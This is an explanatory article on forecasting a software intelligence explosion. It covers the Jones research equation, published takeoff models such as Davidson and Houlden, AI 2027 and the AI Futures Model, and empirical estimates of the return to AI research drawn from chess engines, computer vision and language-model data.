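Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a fixed delay to the Jones equation. With the delay, software no longer reaches an infinite level in finite time, but it still accelerates if r is above one. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by r during each delay period. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the total rises by about 39 per cent every three months.

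Delays could matter well before the equation approaches infinity. Chan and colleagues calculate that the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but they report that training runs can currently take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could train a system in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it larger. Ord doubts that the generation time can keep shrinking indefinitely. Once it stops shrinking, growth becomes exponential if each round still improves software by a constant percentage, and it may be far faster than today's growth.

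The smooth equation also ignores that discoveries arrive one at a time and unpredictably. In Li and colleagues' main model, which has no delay, improvements of random size arrive at random moments, more often as software gets better. Software is still certain to reach infinity if r is above one and certain not to otherwise. But the date is now uncertain, and the uncertainty does not shrink relative to the time remaining as the date approaches. A forecaster whose error is typically half the remaining time will still typically be off by about two weeks when a month is left.

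Uncertainty about the exponents makes dates even harder to forecast. Since t* is 1/((λ−β) · g₀), it becomes very long when λ is only slightly above β. Li and colleagues prove that if λ could be arbitrarily close to β, the average waiting time is infinite, even when the average includes only cases in which software eventually reaches infinity.

### Assumptions behind the simple threshold

The comparison of r with one depends on the following assumptions.

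- AI systems can do every research task. If some tasks still need people, a fixed human workforce can hold back the rest.
- The research labour supplied by each chip rises in proportion to A, so η is one and r needs no conversion.
- The share of chips devoted to research stays constant. A small share slows progress without moving the threshold. If a developer transferred more and more chips to paying customers as software improved, the research workforce would grow more slowly than A. Li and colleagues show that this can move the threshold.
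- Research labour is the only input. When research also needs computing power for experiments, Davidson and Houlden multiply λ by a weight below one, which lowers the return.
- λ and β keep their values as the workforce grows from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.
- β is positive, meaning that ideas do get harder to find.
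- Each improvement starts to help research immediately.
- Software can improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden replace this assumption with a ceiling, and subtract a constant from r at every doubling so that it reaches zero there.
- Developers do not stop to understand what the systems have built, check its safety or assess legal risks.
- The stock of chips does not grow. If it did, the number of AI researchers would rise faster than A, and progress could accelerate even with a return somewhat below one.

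## How do published takeoff models use the equation?

Forecasters usually combine the Jones equation with assumptions about how many research tasks AI can do, how much computing power developers have, and how good software can eventually become. Their results differ because they use different assumptions and different values of r.

### The compute-centric framework and GATE

Most of the later models build on Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework. Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain to estimate how much computation would be needed to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do part of the research make more capable systems arrive sooner.

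The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes the loop in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. The share that AI can do depends on effective compute, and one parameter sets how much effective compute must grow for that share to rise from 20 to 100 per cent. Research input depends on this share and on the computing power available for AI workers and for experiments. The Jones equation converts research input into software efficiency, which is A in this framework. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks.

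According to the AI Futures Project, the framework predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040 with Davidson's own settings, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data bring the framework's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

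Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) takes the same approach to training requirements and automation within a larger model of the economy. Under its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying general patterns in the economic effects of automation but warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

Both models continue past the full automation of AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims the models represent that period well. Davidson's later work with Tom Houlden covers only that period.

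### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a developer deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the developer's computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check it.

Research input combines research labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

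I = L^α · C^(1−α)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The exponent α is the weight on labour, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.5, so doubling labour alone raises research input by 41 per cent. Labour is proportional to the software level, A, which they measure in equivalent copies of the old system.

Under these assumptions, the Jones equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(αλ−β), so the return to research is r = αλ/β. For a given r, the product αλ, which Davidson and Houlden call p, determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. Their central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2.

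Each run of the simulation goes through the following steps.

1. Draw random values for the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the limits of software.
2. Divide three months, the recent doubling time of software, by the initial speed-up. The result is the length of the first doubling.
3. Double the software level and move the clock forward by the length of that doubling.
4. Multiply the length by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
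5. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.
6. Return to step 3.

Davidson and Houlden halve Forethought's six-month doubling time for training efficiency to three months. They do this because a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable system, which they consider worth more than extra copies of the old one.

With the median speed-up of eight, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, the second takes about 3 per cent less time.

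### The jump at automation

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after full automation divided by its pace in 2020–2024. It represents a one-time jump in research labour.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of the speed-up in several ways. Researchers asked directly about the effect of abundant research labour gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 times. Answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times, and answers about how much each person would slow down with less computing power implied 21 times. The AI 2027 forecast had used 5 times for an AI system that could do all coding and 417 times for one better than human researchers at everything in AI research. Davidson and Houlden place their own starting system between these two systems.

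They also calculated the jump from the research function. Having 30 times as many researchers work in parallel multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking does not cause the duplication that λ represents. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, eight, because less capable AI systems will already have sped up research and found some of the easier improvements before full automation. Their distribution is log-uniform from 2 to 32, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. If the jump is twice as large, software goes through the same sequence of doublings in half the time.

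### How far software can improve

The distance to the limits of software is the least certain of the four parameters. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two parts, starting with the gap between AI training and human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they estimate that software can improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as a person.

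Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much more efficient than a person a learner could be. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, which is far too little data for its size by the standards of current AI training. Correcting that might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. With several smaller items, these gains total 4 to 14 factors of ten. They lower the upper figure from 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

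The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate and consider every value in the range equally likely. The estimate relies heavily on guesswork, and the gains it implies are much larger than any on record. The biggest documented improvement they cite is a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

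### A return that falls

The distance to the limit also determines how quickly r falls. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so r reaches half its starting value after half the available doublings. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to one, which can happen long before software reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches one after a sixth of the doublings.

Davidson and Houlden draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, centred on 1.2. They base this range on a measured return of about 1.4 in computer vision, adjusted up and down for several differences between that field and automated AI research. Under this distribution, r has a roughly 60 per cent chance of starting above one.

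The table applies the steps above to three starting values of r. The other parameters are set to their medians, which are an eightfold jump, a p of 0.3 and a limit 11 years away. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress corresponds to two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

| Starting r | Share of doublings completed before progress slows | Peak pace, relative to the pace just after the jump | Overall AI progress in the first year |
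|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 1 | About 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times | A little over 4 years |
| 2.4 | 58% | More than 50 times | About 10 years |

If the pace of software progress jumped eightfold and then stayed constant, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress. The median run produces only slightly more. Its r is above one for nearly five months, but by so little that the pace rises only about 30 per cent before it starts to fall.

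No direct evidence supports the assumption that r declines in a straight line. Davidson and Houlden think r might fall much earlier if large improvements require experiments too big for the available chips, or might stay near its starting value until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different random draws and recorded how much progress each run fitted into a short period.

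| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 model came about three years after ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so the one-year results are about 60 and 20 per cent. Making thirty years of progress in one year would require either software gains of about 30 orders of magnitude or an entirely new approach to AI.

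The initial speed-up alone would give close to the same one-year results. If progress neither accelerated nor slowed afterwards, and limits are ignored, fitting three years of progress into one takes a sixfold speed-up, and fitting in ten years takes a twentyfold speed-up. Under the log-uniform range for the initial speed-up, the chances of speed-ups that large are 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as in the full simulation. Later acceleration raises the total in some runs and deceleration lowers it in others, and at these two thresholds the effects roughly cancel.

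They do not cancel out over four months. At a constant pace, making three years of progress in four months would require an eighteenfold jump, which has a 21 per cent chance, about half the probability in the simulations. Making ten years of progress in that time would require a sixtyfold jump, which is outside the range, yet 12 per cent of the simulated runs make that much progress. The return to research therefore affects the chance of extreme speed much more than it affects the claim that several years of progress would probably fit into one year.

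Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. One accounts for the time needed to train new systems. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the developer has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software. If software previously had to double five times for the pace to double, it now has to double six times. This adjustment hardly changed the results. It weakens acceleration, but it also weakens deceleration, because a developer whose progress is slowing can lengthen its training runs.

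The other change, which had a larger effect, was to have the boost from AI build up over five years instead of arriving all at once. This version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit to 14 years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent, and they attribute the increase to these more favourable values.

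### AI 2027's milestones

The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, relied less on measured returns to research. Its forecasters listed a series of increasingly capable AI systems, from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, and estimated how long people would need to get from each system to the next without help from AI. They then estimated how much AI would speed up research at each milestone and used a simulation to convert the human working time into calendar time.

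The forecasters still used a return to research in their calculation. According to the AI Futures Project, they derived it from their estimate of the human time needed for the first step, which gave values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. With computing power fixed, each doubling of research speed takes 64 per cent as long as the previous one at a value of 2.77, and 78 per cent as long at 1.56.

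Davidson and Houlden converted the AI 2027 median into their own units and got about six years of progress in eight months. Their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of faster progress than that.

The companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive mistakenly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software. This is Romer's assumption, which sets β to zero in the Jones equation, and the forecasters had not realised they were making it. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt the forecast in December 2025, the date given by median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from correcting this mistake and lowering the estimated speed-up from AI systems that could automate only part of the work.

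### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses one set of equations for the years before and after full automation. In the model, AI first takes over coding, then takes over choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally surpasses the best human researchers. The developer's computing power grows throughout.

In the model, A is software efficiency, measured by the computation needed to train a system to a given level. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the developer can run. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", which is how much researchers learn from each experiment by choosing and interpreting experiments well. The product is the research input in a Jones equation. Doubling taste therefore doubles research input, while doubling coding labour has a limited effect when chips are scarce.

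For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better taste. If better taste alone is enough to cause one, it calls the result a "taste-only singularity". Two exponents determine whether this happens. With the December 2025 median settings, each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by 19 per cent (a factor of 2^0.248) but makes further improvements 24 per cent harder (a factor of 2^0.315). The second effect is larger, so progress slows. The return to research is 0.248/0.315, or 0.79, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last.

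These settings are uncertain, and in 38 per cent of simulations each doubling does take less time than the last. Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because growing computing power and better coding both contribute. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameters that gave a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. In the slower simulations the intelligence explosion dies out, and reaching superintelligence takes further increases in computing power. In every case progress levels off at an assumed limit to intelligence.

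### Where the models disagree

The models differ in what they include and also in what they try to predict.

| Model | What A measures | Research input | Computing power | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) | Software efficiency | Human and AI work on many tasks, with experiments | Grows | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE (2025) | Software efficiency | Human and AI work on many tasks, with experiments | Grows | AGI in 2034 |
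| Davidson and Houlden | Equivalent number of copies of an AI system | AI labour and computing power for experiments, weighted equally | Fixed | About a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one |
| AI Futures Project | Software efficiency | Experiments run, multiplied by research taste | Grows | 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year |

The last two headline results are hard to compare, because one measures progress on fixed hardware and the other measures the time between two milestones while hardware improves. Their returns to research, r, are easier to compare. If r stays constant, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, regardless of λ or the scale used to measure software.

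| Model | Central value of r | Length of each doubling of research speed, relative to the last | What ends the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 2.77 and 1.56 | 64% and 78% | The forecast stops at superintelligence |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 at the start | 89% at the start | r falls to zero at a limit 6 to 16 years away |
| AI Futures Project, taste only | 0.79 | 120% | An assumed limit to intelligence |

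The gap between 1.2 and 0.79 comes mainly from how much research speeds up in each model when software improves. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. With p at 0.3, this makes research about 52 per cent faster. In the AI Futures Model, the improvement in taste from the same doubling makes research 19 per cent faster. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of training efficiency makes ideas about 41 per cent harder to find, compared with 24 per cent in the AI Futures Model, but this offsets only part of the difference.

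The AI Futures Project argues that taste is a more natural measure of research ability than an equivalent number of parallel workers. However, it infers how quickly taste improves from how quickly AI systems have moved through the range of human performance on other measures. Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from data on research and software progress, but those data come from computer vision, and their conversion of better capabilities into additional copies is speculative. Neither approach directly measured how much better AI systems were getting at choosing experiments.

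The ranges overlap far more than one would expect from the central values. In 17 per cent of the AI Futures Model's simulations, doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in AI 2027, where each doubling takes about 70 per cent as long as the one before. In Davidson and Houlden's model, shrinking that quickly requires an r above about 2.06, which has a 25 per cent chance under their range.

Growing computing power narrows the range of outcomes in the AI Futures Model. Even if r is below one, a developer whose hardware keeps improving can reach superintelligence a few years later. The AI Futures Project therefore assigns less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than AI 2027 did.

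The models also differ in how sudden the jump is. In Davidson and Houlden's main simulation, it is sudden. In the models that divide research into tasks, most of the speed-up can arrive before AI takes over the last task. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, models little besides this gradual speed-up. It combines labour and computing power in a Cobb–Douglas function, uses a Jones equation for software, and lets the share of automated tasks rise along an S-shaped curve as software improves. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of the tasks doubles the human labour available for each of the others.

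### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its model several times during 2026, and its forecast of when AI would automate coding moved steadily earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead.

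The August update also changed the post-automation model to simulate the training run that a developer needs before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had found almost no effect when they allowed for training time, but they had assumed that developers could shorten training whenever progress sped up. A test of research taste by P-Zero Research favoured faster takeoffs. The AI Futures Project reports that, after seeing the results, Lifland raised the estimated rate at which taste improves by about 10 per cent and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 times to 4.

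Less than three months later, new evidence put the model's forecasts in doubt. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

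Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for AI that makes all human researchers unnecessary was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the forecast later, because the speed-up had then grown more slowly than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7. All the forecasters, using several methods, concluded that such AI would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They had not settled on an explanation for the model's error.

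The November evidence is more informative about the approach to full automation than about r. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A modest rise in AI capabilities had produced a large rise in useful research labour, which strengthens one link in the feedback loop. But the speed-up happened while developers were still adding computing power. If many new algorithms work only at larger training scales, software could improve much more slowly once computing power stops growing.

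## How large are the returns to AI software research?

The takeoff models use central values of r from 0.79 to 2.77, none of which comes from a direct measurement of research on leading AI systems. AI companies do not publish the records this would require. Researchers have instead estimated r from a chess program, academic fields with some record of software progress, and rough growth figures for AI companies. Their central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

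### Four estimation methods

The Jones equation has three unknown constants, θ, λ and β. Two measurements of the software level, with a record of the research done between them, give one equation. An analyst therefore needs at least four measurements to solve for all three constants, and more if progress is partly random. Few fields have that many measurements. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods, which suit different amounts of data.

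The simplest way to estimate the returns is to divide the average growth rate of software by the average growth rate of research input. Even away from a balanced growth path, this ratio works well if research input keeps rising and λ is large, because the latest and largest efforts account for most of the progress. If λ is small, the software level depends more on effort spread over many earlier years, and the ratio can be far off. Erdil and colleagues recommend this method only for rough calculations.

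Linear regression estimates the two exponents separately. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate form of the Jones equation gives

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

so β and λ are the slopes of a straight-line relationship. The method needs frequent readings, so that research input hardly changes between one and the next. It also needs a technology that improves in every interval, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. American productivity fails this condition, since it fell between 1976 and 1983.

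Maximum likelihood estimation adds a random term to the Jones equation and finds the constants that make the observed record most probable. It can handle setbacks and sudden jumps, and it is the most accurate of the four methods when data is plentiful and the randomness is modelled well. A poor model of the randomness can distort the estimates. Erdil and colleagues found that estimates of λ, β and r changed substantially depending on whether the model assumed that simultaneous research efforts shared the same random shocks or had independent ones.

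Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the constants, and revises it using the data. It gives an answer even when there are fewer data points than unknowns, but the answer then depends partly on the prior.

All four methods assume that the analyst has counted the right research. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum test, that an equation including the input measure should fit the data better than one in which λ is zero, meaning that technology improves at a rate unaffected by research. They warn that often no available input measure passes. The measure that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy fails, because even if research effort had no effect, chance would produce an improvement in fit as large as the observed one about 13 per cent of the time. That dataset alone is therefore not enough to show that the growing number of researchers drove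 American productivity.

### The Stockfish study

Stockfish, the open-source chess engine, is the field with the best data. Whenever developers release an improved version, the project estimates how many Elo points it has gained. The project has also measured how many points the engine gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues combined the two to express each improvement as a saving in computation:

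A(new) / A(old) = exp(Elo gain / 143)

The constant 143 gives the doubling for every 99 points mentioned earlier. The conversion produced 255 readings of A.

Research input is measured as the number of tests run each day, which mixes human effort with hardware because each test requires both a person's idea and computing time.

The record contains one large jump in efficiency, in 2020, when the developers began to evaluate board positions with a small neural network. Under a model with ordinary bell-curve randomness, such a jump would be nearly impossible, and fitting it could distort the exponents. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions in which large upward jumps are rare but not extraordinary. They then refitted the model 100 times by bootstrapping, which varies the data artificially to see how much the estimates change.

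| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Unlike the American data, the chess data pass the minimum test. If testing had no effect on progress, an improvement in fit this large would occur by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two versions of the model to the first 80 per cent of the readings, one with λ fixed at zero, so that effort has no effect, and one with λ free. They then checked both against the remaining 20 per cent. The likelihood of those later readings was about 16 times as high under the version with λ free. That advantage is modest, and they think a different specification or additional controls could overturn it.

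The estimated return is only a little over one standard error below one, so the study cannot rule out acceleration. It also cannot separate cause from effect, because developers may run more tests when improvements are coming easily. Economists usually address this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only through effort, but Erdil and colleagues found no suitable one. The resulting error could make the estimate too high or too low.

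Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the other fields because of its data. It regards the result as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines. That resemblance is uncertain, because Stockfish's developers have a single score to improve and can test a change with little compute, while AI developers work on many abilities at once and may need a large training run to test an idea.

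### Fields with a single data point

In most fields, the only available figure for software progress is an average rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues applied Bayesian updating to four of these fields: computer vision, in which programs interpret images; reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together; and linear programming, which finds the best use of resources under fixed constraints. Progress in reinforcement learning here means that the system needs less practice to reach a given skill.

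Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the different authors who had published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The authorship growth rates in the table are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Field | Period | Software doubles every | Authors grow each year by | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
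| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers have the highest return, even though they improved far more slowly than computer vision, because so few additional people worked on them. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

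The prior for r has a median of one and a 90 per cent range from about 0.03 to 37. Updating on a single growth rate narrows that range a great deal, but it mostly constrains the ratio of the exponents. In computer vision, the 90 per cent range for λ still runs from 0.29 to 6.0, which is too wide to be much use for predicting how progress would respond to a sudden jump in research labour.

The prior also allows only positive values of λ, so these estimates assume that research effort matters. With one measurement per field, nobody can check that assumption the way Erdil and colleagues did for chess, or whether the Jones equation fits at all.

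The ranges may also be too narrow, because the doubling times are uncertain. For computer vision, Tadepalli cites a central figure of 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. With authorship growing by 89 per cent a year, simple division gives a return of 3.3 for a doubling time of 4 months and 0.5 for 25 months.

### Training efficiency, running efficiency and new abilities

The figures for A also measure different things in different fields. Those for chess, SAT and linear programming are based on the computation needed to run a program, the one for computer vision on the computation needed to train a model, and the one for reinforcement learning on the amount of practice needed. Only a return for running efficiency can be compared with 1 without conversion.

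How a return for training efficiency converts into one for running efficiency depends on the kind of improvement. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the size of a language model without loss of performance. Running the model then takes half the computation. Training it takes a quarter, because each training example takes half as much computation to process and, according to a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the smaller model needs only half as many examples. Training efficiency has doubled twice and running efficiency once. Other improvements, such as faster ways of carrying out the same calculations, increase both equally. A return of 1.4 for training efficiency therefore corresponds to a return between 0.7 and 1.4 for running efficiency.

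Davidson and Houlden convert it to about one. They then raise the figure to between one and two, because developers can also make a model cheaper to run after training it by removing unneeded connections, storing its numbers less precisely, or training a smaller model to imitate it.

Some of these savings require more computation during training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or first train a large model for a small one to copy. In a study that Tadepalli cites, cutting running computation tenfold in such ways took 10 to 100 times as much training computation. Running costs have fallen partly because developers spent more on training, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would be less able to keep doing this.

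Efficiency measures also leave out new abilities, which Forethought argues have mattered more than efficiency gains. Most of the growth in AI's economic value has come from tasks that earlier systems could not do, and developers were more excited by the more capable GPT-4 than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly cheaper and faster than GPT-3.5.

Davidson and Houlden include abilities in r by converting them into additional copies of the old system. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use two, which by itself raises the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to 2.8. The same research history can give a return of 0.7 or 2.8, depending on which improvements count as software progress and how the analyst converts them.

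Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency from capability differently. Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency at that task. Only the ability to do additional tasks counts as a gain in capability, which Tadepalli models in a separate condition.

### How fast AI software improves

Even for efficiency alone, published rates of progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest and lowest of the four rates in Tadepalli's calculation come from two papers by Gundlach and colleagues.

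The highest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 6.8. The data cover few models and only April 2024 to November 2025.

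The lowest estimate comes from retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the savings to the largest training runs. The innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that save a larger share of the computation in larger training runs multiplied efficiency by 2,700. The rest multiplied it by about 2.6 over the 11 years, or roughly 9 per cent a year.

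The distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips is fixed during one. Part of the measured progress may have come from the growth of training runs, which made existing innovations more valuable. However, the 9 per cent figure is probably too low as a forecast, because a new method whose benefit depends on scale still helps in today's training runs, which are already very large.

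Estimates of the rate of AI software progress vary widely. Across 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023, the training computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year. Forethought cites rough OpenAI estimates for game-playing systems, whose training efficiency doubled every four months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Over a full year, the Dota rate would have produced a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

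The table shows how r depends on the rate of software progress if staff at AI companies grow 2.4-fold a year. The values of r are ratios of continuous growth rates, so they assume that progress has been steady. The 1.5-fold rate is hypothetical, and the threefold rate is a round figure close to several of the measured ones. The last column adds computing power to the research input.

| Rate of software progress | Gain per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
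|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, without gains that depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Hypothetical slow progress | 1.5 times | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Training efficiency, computer vision | 2.5 times | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Training efficiency, language models | 2.7 times | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Round figure | 3 times | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Running efficiency, open-weight models | 3.2 times | 1.34 | 1.02 |
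| Price of running language models | 10 times | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Forethought cites prices halving every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to a tenfold fall each year, but better software is not the only cause. The price of reaching a particular score on a particular test has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and score. Prices are therefore a poor guide to the return on software research unless an analyst can separate out the other causes, as Gundlach and colleagues tried to do.

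### What counts as research input

The denominator of r is growth in research input, and estimates of it vary almost as much. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and Epoch AI's data show 2.4-fold annual growth for AI companies. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff have grown by only about 23 per cent a year.

Erdil and colleagues warn that in young fields, a narrow measure of research input, such as the number of people working on the leading projects, can grow much faster than a broad measure that includes everyone working on related problems, because the narrow measure starts from a small base. If software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the estimated return is about 1.1 using the growth rate of research input at leading companies and 4.4 using the rate for the whole sector.

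Leading companies use ideas from universities and from one another, so their own headcount captures only part of the effort behind their progress. But a headcount of the wider sector includes many people whose work on products or other problems doesn't make the best models more efficient. The relevant research effort probably grows at a rate between those of the two measures.

Computing power complicates the denominator further, because researchers also use chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose figures Tadepalli reports, estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and that spending on it grows 3.7-fold a year. Weighting the continuous growth rates of compute and staff by their shares gives

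0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

compared with 0.85 for staff alone. Research input then grows about 3.2-fold a year, and every value of r in the table falls by about a quarter. The lower values are returns to staff and computing power together. If chips are fixed and labour cannot easily replace them, the return to labour alone is lower still.

Headcounts also leave out the research that AI systems now do. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research input during the years the estimate covers. That assumption was reasonable for most of the period, but data from 2026 onwards will need a different measure. Counting only people would understate the growth of research input and so overstate r.

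The staffing figures and efficiency rates also cover different periods. Most of the staffing figures begin in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency rates that Tadepalli uses start around 2012. If software progress sped up after companies began hiring so quickly, dividing the older rates by the recent growth in staff underestimates the return.

### Estimates for language models and automated research

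Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. Their central estimate of the return was 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The language model estimate is one of the few whose range is entirely above one. But paper counts miss unpublished work inside companies and ideas borrowed from other fields. The true return is lower than estimated if this missing effort grew faster than the number of papers, and higher if it grew more slowly.

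Forethought used judgement to combine evidence from several fields. It started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and added a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. For problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, or about 3.6 with continuous growth rates. Forethought advises particular caution about this figure.

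Forethought then considered improvements that the efficiency data omit. Fine-tuning, tools and faster thinking multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might plausibly double it again. Forethought settled on a range of one to four for the r of AI software under recent conditions.

Those conditions included rapidly growing hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not keep expanding their experiments and would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of computing. Forethought therefore halved its range to between 0.5 and 2. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if better prompting and tools can achieve a lot without them.

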